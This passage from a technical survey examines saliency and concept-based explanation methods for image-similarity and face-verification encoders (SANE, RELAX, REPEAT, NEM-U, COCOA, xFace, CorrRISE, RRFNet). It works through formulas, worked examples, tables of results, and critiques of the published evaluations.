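Full SANE does best on both collections, and adding the map term helps in each. But on animals, TCAV alone achieves most of the drop without using the image pair. Many of the animal explanations may therefore reflect the attributes the model relies on in general more than what the two photographs in a pair have in common. The replacements are also imperfect, because a new image can differ in several attributes at once.

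Colours allow a cleaner test, since one can recolour an item without changing anything else. In an example from Plummer and colleagues, the model gave a white dress and black leggings a score of 0.16, and SANE selected "white" as the explanation for the dress's part in the match. Recolouring the dress black raised the score to 0.67, while three other colours lowered it to −0.08, −0.34 and −0.15. Colour clearly affects the score here, but the word "white" does not show whether being white helps or harms the match. A map with similarity and dissimilarity regions would show this.

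SANE also depends on someone having labelled the attributes, and it shows only the top one. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, address both limits. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few recurring directions, which they call concepts. They then remove one concept at a time from the embeddings a and b of the two images and add up the drops in similarity s:

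importance(c) = [s(a, b) − s(a without c, b)] + [s(a, b) − s(a, b without c)]

This treats the two images equally but never alters both at once, so it avoids the conflict over the button. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the most important concept was stripes, followed by others including the neckline and the contrast between garment and background. A single label would have missed the others, and a shop would probably not want its search engine to use the contrast with the background.

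Roberts and colleagues predicted the cosine similarity of new pairs from the importances with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 when they blurred parts of the images instead. Some of this advantage follows from the method itself, since they prove that the importances add up to twice the similarity if the concepts reconstruct the embeddings exactly and the similarity is a dot product. The concepts also have no names, so a person has to work out from sample image patches that a given direction represents "stripes".

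### Guessing which image the model prefers

Plummer and colleagues tested their explanations on people with a guessing game. In each question, participants saw an image A and two candidates, B and C, and guessed which candidate the model had scored as the better match for A. If an explanation helps people understand the model, they should guess better with it. Each of the 59 participants played one of seven versions of the game and answered 10 of the 50 questions.

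| Explanation shown | Fashion, correct | Fashion, found it helpful | Animals, correct | Animals, found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random maps | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| RISE maps | 56.7% | 100.0% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| Most likely attributes | 62.5% | 66.7% | 53.1% | 69.2% |
| SANE attributes | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Random maps and SANE attributes | 65.8% | 75.0% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
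| RISE maps and SANE attributes | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

On fashion, RISE maps lowered participants' accuracy from 66.0 to 56.7 per cent, although everyone who saw the maps called them helpful. Plummer and colleagues suggest that people misread why the map highlighted a region. The maps may also have been a poor fit for the task, because they show where each similarity comes from and participants had to judge which of two similarities was larger.

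On animals, RISE maps raised participants' accuracy from 42.0 to 53.8 per cent, which is from below chance (50 per cent) to slightly above it. Random maps, which contain no information about the model, produced about two-thirds of that gain, raising accuracy to 50.0 per cent.

The study was so small that chance could explain both the drop of 9.3 points on fashion and the rise of 11.8 on animals. Each question received only one to four responses per version. The percentages of people who found an explanation helpful, such as 87.5, suggest groups of about eight people, who would have given about 80 answers in total. Two groups of that size would have to differ by roughly 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

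The same holds for the attributes. On both collections, participants were more accurate with SANE's words than with no explanation or with RISE maps alone, but the lead over no explanation on fashion was only 2.9 points. Adding RISE maps to the words raised accuracy slightly on fashion and lowered it by 8.8 points on animals. Some of the sentences may have been hard to use. One question told participants that B matched A "because B is smart" and C matched A "because C is bulbous", and left them to decide which reason had more influence on the model.

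There is better evidence that users can like a map without benefiting from it. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heat maps, mostly for image classification. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55.3 per cent found some benefit, 29.8 per cent found some harm and 70.2 per cent found no effect on at least one measure. The percentages overlap because a study can report several results. Müller left out image retrieval, but warns that users in general often rate explanations highly without performing any better.

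Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) got clearer results from a later guessing game. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, they asked 41 people to guess whether a text encoder had rated two sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Each person answered 30 questions about 10 sentence pairs and saw several kinds of explanation. People guessed significantly better from explanations that took interactions between words into account than from those that scored each word separately. However, nobody guessed without an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether any of the explanations helped people guess better than they would have on their own.

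## Comparing an image with masked copies of itself

In image search and clothes matching, the reference is a second item. But a researcher who has trained an encoder on unlabelled photographs may want to know which parts of a single photograph determine its embedding. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2023) made this possible by using the photograph as its own reference. The method masks the photograph at random thousands of times and measures how similar each masked copy's embedding is to the original's.

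### How RELAX scores a pixel

Let h = F(x) be the embedding of the full image, h̄ = F(x ⊙ M) the embedding of a copy under a random mask M, and s the cosine similarity. The importance of a pixel λ is

R(λ) = E[ s(h, h̄) · M(λ) ]

A pixel scores highly if the copies that keep it stay close to the original. RELAX estimates the expectation by applying 3,000 RISE masks to an image of 224 × 224 pixels, with black as the fill value. The formula divides the sum by the number of masks, but the program that Wickstrøm and colleagues used in their experiments divides it by the total mask weight at the pixel, so the score is the average similarity between the original and the copies that keep the pixel.

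The method works for any function that turns an image into a vector. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied it to HOG, a hand-designed function that records the directions of edges. For a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the maps for two neural encoders highlighted the cat, while the map for HOG put much of its weight on a cord running along the stairs, because a sharp line has a large effect on a function that records edges.

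### Importance is not the same as similarity

A RELAX map cannot replace a map of the distance between two items. In the three-region example, the full image has the embedding (3, 2). The masked image's similarity to the original is 0.555 when A is hidden, 0.832 when B is hidden and 1 when C is hidden. A and B therefore both matter to the embedding, although B moves it away from the reference (1, 0).

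The table gives the average similarity over the masks that keep each region, with the undefined cosine again counted as 0.

| Reference | Masks that keep A | Masks that keep B | Masks that keep C | All masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.916 | 0.416 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| The image itself | 0.916 | 0.777 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

B lies below the overall mean in the first row and above it in the second. Someone who used a RELAX map to explain why two photographs match could therefore pick out what makes them differ. Also, when an image is its own reference, the full image has the maximum similarity of 1, so hiding one region at a time can never raise the similarity and cannot reveal dissimilarity regions.

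### How many masks are enough

RELAX estimates an average from random masks, so its scores contain sampling error. Since s and M both lie between 0 and 1, changing one of N masks changes the average by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value, then gives

P( |R̄ − R| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²)

where R̄ is the estimate. Setting the right-hand side to δ, the accepted risk of a larger error, gives the number of masks:

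N ≥ −ln(δ/2) / (2t²)

Wickstrøm and colleagues state that 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99, but their formula gives a bound three times as large. With δ = 0.01, −ln(δ/2) is 5.30, so t = √(5.30/6,000) ≈ 0.030. A bound of 0.01 would require about 26,500 masks. The mistake appears in both the 2021 preprint of *RELAX* and the journal version.

The bound is conservative, and the group found much smaller errors on ten photographs. It applies to only one pixel, but the same reasoning gives an error bound of 0.052 that holds for all 50,176 pixels of a map at once with the same probability. The bound also assumes that similarities are never negative, which is true for encoders whose outputs are all zero or positive. If similarities can range from −1 to 1, the same guarantee requires four times as many masks.

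### The uncertainty estimate

RELAX also gives each pixel an uncertainty, the spread of the similarities around the pixel's score:

U(λ) = E[ (s(h, h̄) − R(λ))² · M(λ) ]

The uncertainty U is meant to mark a score as less trustworthy when the similarity varies widely among the copies that keep the pixel. In the three-region example, using the program's weighting, U is 0.007 for A, 0.050 for B and 0.144 for C. A has the lowest value because keeping A holds the similarity between 0.832 and 1, and C has the highest because the similarity still varies widely when C is kept. These scores come from all possible masks and have no sampling error, so more masks would not reduce U. It therefore does not show how far a score might change if someone ran the method again.

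U-RELAX, the filtered version, sets a pixel's score to zero if its uncertainty reaches a threshold. In a photograph of two birds, one behind the other, it removed the bird in the background from the map. The threshold in the main experiments is the image's median uncertainty, so U-RELAX discards about half of the pixels in every image, however reliable the map is. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. For one encoder, lowering it by 5 per cent reduced a faithfulness score from 22.9 to 12.8.

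### Comparison with gradient maps

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared RELAX with several gradient methods on three versions of ResNet50. One was trained with labels, and the other two, SimCLR and SwAV, were trained on unlabelled photographs. Each test used 1,000 images and three runs.

The pointing game, run here on photographs from PASCAL VOC, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on a labelled object. Monotonicity, the faithfulness score, measures the correlation between the size of the pixel scores and the uncertainty in a classifier's probability estimates. Both are percentages, and higher is better.

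| Method | Pointing game, labels | Pointing game, SimCLR | Pointing game, SwAV | Monotonicity, labels | Monotonicity, SimCLR | Monotonicity, SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 82.8 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 12.8 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 19.6 | 18.6 | 18.5 |
| RELAX | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 18.3 | 20.2 | 21.3 |
| U-RELAX | 86.4 | 85.0 | 84.1 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

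RELAX locates objects best, but this is only indirect evidence that its maps are correct. If an encoder relies on the background, an accurate map should miss the object. The monotonicity test has a more serious flaw, because it measures whether the highlighted pixels matter to AlexNet, the classifier it used, and not whether they matter to the encoders that the maps explain.

The gradient baselines were also weak. The group averaged the gradients of all the embedding's coordinates, which gives the gradient of the average coordinate, a quantity with no particular meaning. Rotating the embedding space would change the resulting map even though every distance stayed the same.

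Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, offer a better way to adapt methods made for classifiers. They replace the class score with the dot product between the embedding of the original and that of an altered copy x̃:

g(x̃) = F(x) · F(x̃)

Like RELAX, this uses the input as its own reference, but it keeps the lengths of the vectors. If the underlying method produces scores that add up to the output, the new scores add up to ‖F(x)‖², apart from a constant baseline. In the three-region example, A gets 3 × 3 = 9, B gets 2 × 2 = 4 and C gets 0, for a total of 13, the squared length of (3, 2). B's score is again positive because the scores still measure what makes up the embedding.

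*Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) compared RELAX with gradient methods adapted in this way. RELAX still located objects better. For the ResNet50 trained with labels, 71.9 per cent of RELAX's top-ranked pixels on VOC fell inside the objects' boxes, compared with 56.7 per cent for integrated gradients. The paper also measured monotonicity on a classifier when explaining that classifier's own last embedding layer. RELAX had no advantage on this more relevant test, scoring 0.463 compared with 0.512 for integrated gradients.

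Wickstrøm and colleagues showed 13 participants ten photographs, each with six maps in random order, and asked them to choose the map that best matched how they themselves would explain the important content of the photograph. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, U-RELAX 29, the three gradient methods 21 together and random noise one. The participants had no information about which parts of the photographs the encoder used, so the votes measure how sensible the maps look to people rather than how accurate they are.

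### REPEAT: is the pixel important or not?

A pixel's score can vary a lot even when the pixel is clearly important. If scores above 2 count as important, pixels at 5.6 ± 1.2 and 5.6 ± 0.1 are both clearly important, but RELAX would assign the first a higher uncertainty. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes ten RELAX maps of the same image and marks a pixel as important in each map where its score is at least that map's mean. If a share p of the maps mark the pixel, its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is zero when all the maps agree and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly.

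The full method counts each mark as the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that map, instead of as 1, to keep a ranking among the important pixels. A pixel that all ten maps mark as important, each time at 90 per cent of the map's highest score, then has p = 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.09, even though the maps do not differ at that pixel.

To save time, REPEAT uses fewer masks per map. The group derived a new bound that multiplies the old number of masks by the gap between the highest and lowest similarity. They measured these as 0.84 and 0.50, so the gap is 0.34. They conclude that keeping the error within 0.035 with a probability of 0.95 requires 1,258 masks, but their formula gives 512. Multiplying by 0.84 instead of 0.34 gives 1,265, close to their figure. Using 0.84 is also safer, because the averaged values s · M are zero wherever the mask hides the pixel, so they range from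 0 to 0.84. The group settled on about 1,000 masks, so a REPEAT map takes about 10,000 encoder runs, compared with 3,000 for RELAX.

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the uncertainty maps with a faster form of the parameter randomisation test. The test measures whether randomising the model's weights makes a map more spread out, as it should, and a positive score is a pass. On VOC with ResNet50, REPEAT scored 0.48 and RELAX scored −0.08. RELAX had almost no chance of passing because its uncertainty was already nearly the same everywhere in the image. The entropy of its uncertainty maps, which measures their spread, was 10.82, and the highest possible value for 224 × 224 pixels is ln 50,176, also 10.82. This evenness would also explain why a slightly lower threshold changes U-RELAX so much.

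The group also tested whether uncertainty rises for unfamiliar images. They mixed VOC photographs with satellite images and scored how well total uncertainty separated the two. A score of 1 meant that every satellite image had higher uncertainty than every photograph, and 0 meant the reverse. With ResNet50, REPEAT scored 1.000 and RELAX 0.000, so RELAX was consistently more certain about the satellite images. But REPEAT made the same mistake when the unfamiliar images were small pictures of clothes and the encoder was a vision transformer, scoring 0.001. The group suspects that REPEAT rated the large black backgrounds in these pictures as unimportant with high certainty. Low uncertainty in a REPEAT map therefore doesn't guarantee that the image is of a kind familiar to the encoder.

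### NEM-U: training a network to draw the mask

RELAX took about two seconds per image in the tests by Møller and colleagues, too slow for video. Their method, NEM-U, trains a second network that predicts a mask directly in 0.002 seconds. Unlike RELAX, this network needs access to the encoder's intermediate layers. It also has to be trained for each encoder, which is worthwhile only for someone who needs many maps.

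During training, the encoder stays fixed and the second network learns to keep a small part of the image that preserves the embedding. Let p be the similarity between the original and the kept part, q the similarity between the kept and the hidden part, and |m| the size of the mask. The printed loss, which training makes as small as possible, works out to

loss = −(1.5 + q) · p + |m|

Møller and colleagues intend the term with q to make the kept and hidden parts different, so that the mask doesn't cut an object in half. With these signs, the term instead rewards masks that leave similar content on both sides. If p is 0.9, raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the first term from −1.44 to −2.16. This may be a misprint, but the results show a related problem. The hidden part was more similar to the original than the kept part was, at 0.93 versus 0.90 for SimCLR on VOC and 0.95 versus 0.90 for SwAV.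 The hidden part was several times larger, which gives it an advantage, but the embedding clearly did not depend on the kept part alone. A NEM-U mask shows a small part that is enough to approximate the embedding, but other parts may do so equally well.

NEM-U's maps are more concentrated than RELAX's. For the encoder trained with labels, 82.3 per cent of the total score on VOC fell inside the objects' boxes, compared with 59.9 per cent for RELAX. However, RELAX ranked individual pixels better. NEM-U's maps also depend on the photographs used to train its second network. Training on COCO photographs produced much denser masks than training on VOC photographs, so part of a map may reflect the second network's training data instead of the encoder.

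### Comparing with a corpus and a foil

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that RELAX and label-free explainability can answer only one question, what keeps an image close to itself. A user may instead want to know why a photograph resembles dogs in general, or why it resembles dogs more than cats. Their method, COCOA, measures similarity to a set of chosen examples, the corpus C, and subtracts similarity to a contrasting set, the foil V:

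γ(x) = mean of cos(F(x), F(c)) over c in C − mean of cos(F(x), F(v)) over v in V

RISE or a similar method can then explain γ. As with the masked references of Plummer and colleagues, the averages collapse into a single vector:

γ(x) = (F(x) / ‖F(x)‖) · (c̄ − v̄)

where c̄ and v̄ are the means of the corpus and foil embeddings after scaling each to length 1. The map shows which parts move the image towards the corpus and away from the foil. Anything that brings the image equally close to both cancels out, such as a feature shared by nearly all photographs.

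In the three-region example, let the corpus be the single vector (1, 0) and the foil (0, 1). The full image has γ = 0.832 − 0.555 = 0.277. Hiding A lowers γ to −1 and hiding B raises it to 1, so A scores 1.277 and B scores −0.723. Without the foil, B scored only −0.168. The foil makes B's negative role much clearer because B points in the same direction as the foil.

To find out whether the corpus, the foil or both help, Lin and colleagues compared similarity to the image itself with similarity to a corpus, each with and without a foil. The corpus was 100 training images of one class, and the foil was 1,500 random training images. The table shows insertion scores for integrated gradients on images from the corpus's class. The scores track a classifier's probability for that class, and higher scores are better.

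| Quantity explained | ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 pictures | Bone X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to itself | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.631 |
| Similarity to itself, minus foil | 0.377 | 0.401 | 0.690 |
| Similarity to corpus | 0.377 | 0.355 | 0.653 |
| Similarity to corpus, minus foil (COCOA) | 0.422 | 0.386 | 0.807 |

The corpus and the foil work best together, most clearly on the X-rays, where the task was to tell abnormal from normal bones. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, similarity to the image itself did slightly better on this test, although COCOA had the best deletion score there. COCOA also scored best in every comparison that tracked γ, but that is weaker evidence because γ is the quantity its maps explain.

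A corpus can be small. Lin and colleagues found that one example can work well and that results hardly change beyond 20. The examples need to be similar to each other, though, because COCOA uses only their mean. If half the corpus shows dogs on grass and half dogs on snow, the mean lies between the two groups, and the map may explain a resemblance to a reference that matches neither.

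## Face verification with separate maps for similar and dissimilar regions

A face verification system decides whether two photographs, such as a passport photograph and one taken at a border gate, show the same person. It accepts the pair if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. A map of similar regions can help explain an acceptance. It does little to explain a rejection, because even strangers have some similar features, and the rejected person wants to know which regions kept the score too low. SBSM sets those regions to zero in its map. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) therefore introduced CorrRISE, which makes one map of similar regions and another of dissimilar regions.

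The threshold differs between encoders, so a raw score is hard to interpret. Knoche and Rigoll (2022), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, mention one encoder with a threshold of about 0.2 in cosine distance, on a scale that runs to 2. They turn distances into confidence scores by sorting labelled pairs into narrow bands of distance, computing the share of same-person pairs in each band and fitting a smooth curve. The confidence score estimates how likely a decision is to be correct, but users still need a map to see which parts of the faces mattered.

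### Triplets, MinPlus and xFace

Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, compared three photographs: a probe (the face to identify), a mate (the same person) and a nonmate (someone else). They did so because the nose and the area around the eyes dominate the similarity of most pairs, so maps of pairs reveal little about finer differences. Their maps show which parts of the probe bring it closer to the mate while moving it away from the nonmate. If p, m and n are the three embeddings, the quantity to explain is essentially

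‖p − m‖² − ‖p − n‖²

For embeddings of length 1, this equals 2(cos(p, n) − cos(p, m)). Apart from the sign and the factor of 2, that is COCOA's comparison with one image as the corpus and another as the foil.

Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, object to triplets because a verification system compares the similarity of two photographs with a threshold and uses no third photograph. The objection holds for a border gate. But Williford and colleagues also had in mind an investigator who receives a ranked list of candidates and asks why one ranks above another, and a triplet suits that question well.

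In *True Black-Box Explanation in Facial Analysis*, Mery (2022) presents MinPlus, a method for pairs of faces that averages four maps of a face. For the first map, it removes one soft-edged spot at a time and records the drop in similarity. For the second, it keeps removing whichever remaining spot matters most. The other two maps start from a black image and add spots, individually for one map and cumulatively for the other. The cumulative maps can detect parts that matter only in combination.

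MinPlus involves no randomness, so it gives the same map every time, whereas Mery found that LIME and RISE maps made with 500 masks differed greatly between runs. But MinPlus finally rescales its map to the range 0 to 1, which loses the original zero point. A low value could therefore mean either that a region has no effect or that it makes the faces less similar.

Knoche and Rigoll's method, which later papers call xFace, slides black squares of 7, 14 and 28 pixels across a face image of 112 × 112 pixels. It weights each square by the resulting change in cosine distance and keeps the sign of that change, so it can colour similarity regions green and dissimilarity regions red. In one correctly accepted pair, the eyes and mouth were red because hiding them brought the embeddings of the two photographs even closer.

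xFace has three variants. One compares each masked copy with the intact other face, another with all the masked copies of the other face, and the third hides the same position in both faces. Knoche and Rigoll acknowledge that the maps show only local similarities and cannot reveal broader ones, such as skin colour or the shape of the face.

### From S-RISE to CorrRISE

Lu and Ebrahimi's S-RISE splits a triplet of faces into a matching pair and a non-matching pair and makes RISE maps for each. It weights each of 1,000 masks by the cosine similarity between the masked face and the intact other face. It then rescales the maps according to the difference in similarity between the two pairs. The non-matching pair gets a fainter map, which Lu and Ebrahimi present as the reason the model considers the faces different. However, the rescaling itself would make that map fainter, so the faintness may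 only reflect the low similarity score. The map still shows similar regions and doesn't locate the differences.

CorrRISE replaces the weighted sum with a correlation:

1. It generates 500 masks, each with ten patches of 30 × 30 pixels at random positions. A mask has the value 1 outside the patches and a random value between 0 and 1 inside them, so the patches darken the face to varying degrees.
2. It applies each mask to face A and records the cosine similarity sᵢ to the intact face B.
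3. At each pixel p, it computes the Pearson correlation between the mask values Mᵢ(p) and the similarities sᵢ.
4. Positive correlations form the similarity map of A, and negative ones form the dissimilarity map. The method then repeats the procedure with B masked and A intact.

With a bar for the average over all masks, the correlation is

r(p) = Σᵢ (Mᵢ(p) − M̄(p)) (sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σᵢ (Mᵢ(p) − M̄(p))² · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

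A pixel's r is positive if similarity tends to be high when the pixel is visible, and negative if similarity tends to be high when it is hidden. Subtracting the averages gives the map a natural zero point, which RISE maps lack.

In the three-region example, the reference is again (1, 0), A is a similarity region, B is a dissimilarity region and C has no influence.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
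| RISE average, each region kept half the time | 0.916 | 0.416 | 0.458 |
| Correlation, each region kept half the time | 0.992 | −0.091 | 0 |
| Correlation, every mask hides exactly one region | 0.988 | −0.630 | −0.358 |

With independent masks, the correlation gives all three regions the right sign. In the last row, however, C looks like a dissimilarity region because a mask that hides C must leave A visible. Hiding C therefore correlates with high similarity, even though C itself has no effect on similarity.

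CorrRISE's masks have a weaker form of this problem. Each mask contains ten patches, so a patch that lands on the background leaves one fewer for the face. Background pixels can therefore get negative correlations even if they don't affect the embedding. This may partly explain Lu and colleagues' observation that the dissimilarity maps of matching pairs often highlight irrelevant backgrounds. Drawing the number of patches at random, or deciding separately for each region whether to hide it, would reduce the problem.

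The correlation also does not depend on the size of the changes, so the map would stay the same if every change in similarity were a hundred times smaller. The calculation does not use the threshold either. A region marked as strongly dissimilar may therefore have too small an effect to explain the rejection. Finding out whether a region decided the outcome requires hiding it and checking whether the score crosses the threshold.

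### Why CorrRISE masks one face at a time

Lu and colleagues keep one face intact because a recognition system can match two unrelated faces when both are masked. If the patches always lie fully inside the image, at least one patch covers a pixel near the centre in about 75 per cent of the masks. When two strangers' faces are masked this heavily, little of either face is visible and both images have the same dark squares. This alone can raise their similarity, and the correlation would then mark the hidden parts as dissimilar whatever they looked like.

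The variant of xFace that hides the same position in both faces is open to this error. It also assumes that the same position contains the same facial part, and Knoche and Rigoll acknowledge this by recommending the variant for aligned, frontal photographs. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, by Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), gives a measure of how often this assumption fails. They divided faces into patches and looked for each patch's closest match in another photograph of the same person. The closest match was at the same position for 46.2 per cent of patches in LFW, a standard set of face photographs, but for only 20.3 per cent when one photograph was frontal and the other in profile.

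### Deletion and insertion by verification accuracy

Lu and colleagues adapted the deletion and insertion tests to a system that makes decisions. They track verification accuracy over a whole test set, rather than a class probability or a distance, as they delete pixels from the images or add them to plain images. As before, a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

This version of the test reflects what users care about, but it counts only changes that cross the threshold. A map could highlight regions that strongly affect the similarity and still receive no credit if the pairs' similarity started far above the threshold.

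The first results are for the ArcFace encoder and include only same-person pairs, so accuracy here means the share of those pairs that the system accepts. CPLFW has larger differences in pose than LFW, and Webface-OCC contains partly covered faces.

| Method | Deletion, LFW | Deletion, CPLFW | Deletion, Webface-OCC | Insertion, LFW | Insertion, CPLFW | Insertion, Webface-OCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
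| LIME | 38.48 | 28.83 | 24.04 | 78.72 | 70.59 | 82.15 |
| Adapted RISE | 34.40 | 30.86 | 28.00 | 81.83 | 67.71 | 84.25 |
| xFace | 35.21 | 32.34 | 27.72 | 79.95 | 65.69 | 81.17 |
| MinPlus | 29.98 | 21.27 | 18.32 | 85.24 | 75.24 | 89.22 |
| CorrRISE | 23.29 | 17.60 | 13.24 | 85.70 | 77.88 | 89.70 |

CorrRISE has the best score in every column. Its lead over MinPlus is clear for deletion but very small for insertion on LFW and Webface-OCC. It beats adapted RISE by a wider margin, which suggests that the correlation helps, though the two methods also used different masks.

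CorrRISE's lead over xFace later shrank. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) added a step that blurs every map before testing, because gradient methods produce scattered points that are at an unfair disadvantage in the test. xFace's scores on LFW improved to 25.73 for deletion and 86.79 for insertion, against 24.51 and 86.80 for CorrRISE. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from differences in how smooth the maps were.

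### The dissimilarity maps do worse

The first paper supported its dissimilarity maps only with examples. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024), published by the same group a year later, tested them and also switched CorrRISE to 1,000 masks with fully black patches. Each pair in the test shows two different people, so accuracy is the share of pairs that the system rejects. Deleting the regions that distinguish the two people should make the system accept the pair, so a low deletion score is again better.

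| Method | Deletion, LFW | Deletion, CPLFW | Deletion, CALFW | Insertion, LFW | Insertion, CPLFW | Insertion, CALFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xFace | 75.59 | 50.83 | 62.61 | 92.70 | 87.65 | 91.20 |
| xSSAB | 48.06 | 32.51 | 40.01 | 93.41 | 88.10 | 89.75 |
| FGGB | 44.99 | 29.01 | 36.87 | 93.06 | 88.26 | 88.86 |
| CorrRISE | 79.64 | 53.70 | 64.77 | 90.23 | 84.21 | 87.60 |
| CorrRISE with swapped pixels | 63.65 | 50.18 | 51.28 | 93.60 | 87.70 | 92.12 |

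CALFW pairs photographs taken at different ages. Standard CorrRISE comes last on all three datasets and both tests, although the dissimilarity map was its main innovation. The gradient methods xSSAB and FGGB do far better on deletion, but they need access to the encoder's internals.

Lu and colleagues suggest that images of different people start with a low similarity, so hiding a region changes it too little to measure well. This is probably only part of the explanation. A correlation ignores the size of the changes, and if random noise were obscuring small effects, more masks should help. But increasing the number of masks from 100 to 1,500 improved the deletion score on LFW only from 80.98 to 79.45. A systematic error, such as the effect of the black patches themselves, would fit this result better.

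Their remedy adds a second comparison, with pixels from the other person. For each mask, they take face B and paste in the parts of face A that the mask would hide. If A and B differ strongly there, this composite is less similar to B. The score for the mask becomes

sᵢ + λ · cos(composite, B), where λ = (s − 1) / (s + 1)

and s is the similarity of the intact faces. For strangers with s = 0.2, λ is −0.67, so the composite counts heavily, while for a near-perfect match λ is close to zero. Because λ is negative, masks that hide strongly differing regions now get higher scores, which strengthens the negative correlation at those pixels. On LFW, this lowered the deletion score from 79.64 to 63.65 and gave the highest insertion score in the table. It helped less on CPLFW, perhaps because pasting by position makes little sense when the heads face different ways.

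The test may be flawed. The published procedure deletes pixels from the images of the whole test set, which suggests that both faces in a pair lose pixels. Two strangers could then be judged the same person because both images are mostly blank. Lu and colleagues masked only one face when making the maps to avoid this effect. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) avoids it in the test by deleting pixels only from the probe.

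Zhang and Günther ran CorrRISE on three other sets of faces and found that its dissimilarity maps often marked the background. They also doubt that dissimilar regions always make sense, since it is hard to say which parts of two strangers' faces should differ most. They therefore measured only the similarity maps. CorrRISE did well compared with their own method, which uses gradients to find the small pixel changes that most reduce the similarity. For frontal faces paired with profiles, on the largest of three networks, CorrRISE scored 56.31 for deletion and 96.07 for insertion, compared with 55.82 and 96.24 for their method. For pairs of frontal faces, however, its deletion score was much worse, at 86.46 compared with 65.70.

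### When the model gets a pair wrong

Lu and colleagues show two pairs of strangers that ArcFace accepted as the same person. The similarity maps highlight the nose and mouth, and the dissimilarity maps show no significant region. The S-RISE map of another false match highlights the eyes and mouth.

These maps add little to the score beyond the locations of similar and dissimilar regions. Eyes, noses and mouths also dominate the maps of pairs that ArcFace matched correctly, so an operator cannot identify a false match from a highlighted nose. CorrRISE is weakest at finding dissimilar regions, so an empty dissimilarity map is poor evidence that the model detected no differences. The group could have hidden the nose and mouth in one photograph to see whether the system then rejected the pair, but they do not report such a test.

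The follow-up by Lu and colleagues includes a more informative comparison of two encoders, using photographs of two different people that ArcFace accepted as a match and AdaFace rejected. CorrRISE gave strong similarity regions and very weak dissimilarity regions for ArcFace, but strong dissimilarity regions for AdaFace. The photographs were the same, so the difference between the maps must come from the models or from chance variation in the masks. This is a single, selected example, however, and the maps do not explain why AdaFace was more sensitive to those regions.

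The maps seem most useful when part of a face is hidden. In one pair that ArcFace wrongly rejected, one photograph was frontal and the other showed the head from the side. The dissimilarity map highlighted the left eye, which was visible only in the frontal photograph. In photographs of partly covered faces, it highlighted masks and other obstructions. An operator could then ask for a new photograph. When two fully visible faces differ in overall shape, there may be no single region to highlight.

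### Building the explanation in, or putting it into words

Ozturk and colleagues avoid the need for masking by changing the encoder. Their network, RRFNet, computes a vector for each of several patches and averages them, so the numerator of the cosine similarity is a sum over all pairs of patches:

cos(A, B) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ / (‖Σᵢ aᵢ‖ ‖Σⱼ bⱼ‖)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the patch vectors of the two faces. Each pair of patches contributes an exact share, positive or negative, of the score. Patches of 28 × 28 pixels give 33 per face and 1,089 pairs.

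This transparency did not reduce accuracy. The best version with 56 × 56 patches averaged 95.69 per cent over seven test sets, compared with 95.09 for ArcFace. An RRFNet comparison with the smaller patches took 0.29 seconds on an ordinary processor, including the map, while explaining ArcFace with xFace took 61 seconds and 2,260 runs of the encoder. Ozturk and colleagues also report better deletion and insertion scores than xFace, which in some cases did no better than chance. However, the scores come from different encoders, so the differences may not be due to the maps alone. RRFNet also cannot explain a system already in use, and explaining such systems is the main reason to use occlusion.

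Other recent work explains decisions in words, but these explanations do not always depend on the verification model. *Found in Translation* (2025) maintains that dependence by hiding named parts of the face and listing how much each contributes to the similarity score. By contrast, *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) prompted GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok-4 to explain AdaFace's decisions. GPT-4o named plausible features, such as the shape of the eyebrows and jaw, and in some cases corrected AdaFace's errors. These corrections show that GPT-4o assessed the photographs independently, so its explanations cannot be taken as descriptions of how AdaFace reached its decisions.

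*VerLM* (2026) trains a model to explain matches in words, using datasets of 79,771 face pairs each. A language model wrote the example explanations after being told whether the faces matched. Such examples teach a model to justify a known answer, and a fluent justification can be wrong about what determined the similarity score. One explanation for a non-matching pair even lists shared features, including almond-shaped eyes, a straight nose and a strong jawline.

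## Distance Explainer: ranking masks by the distance they produce

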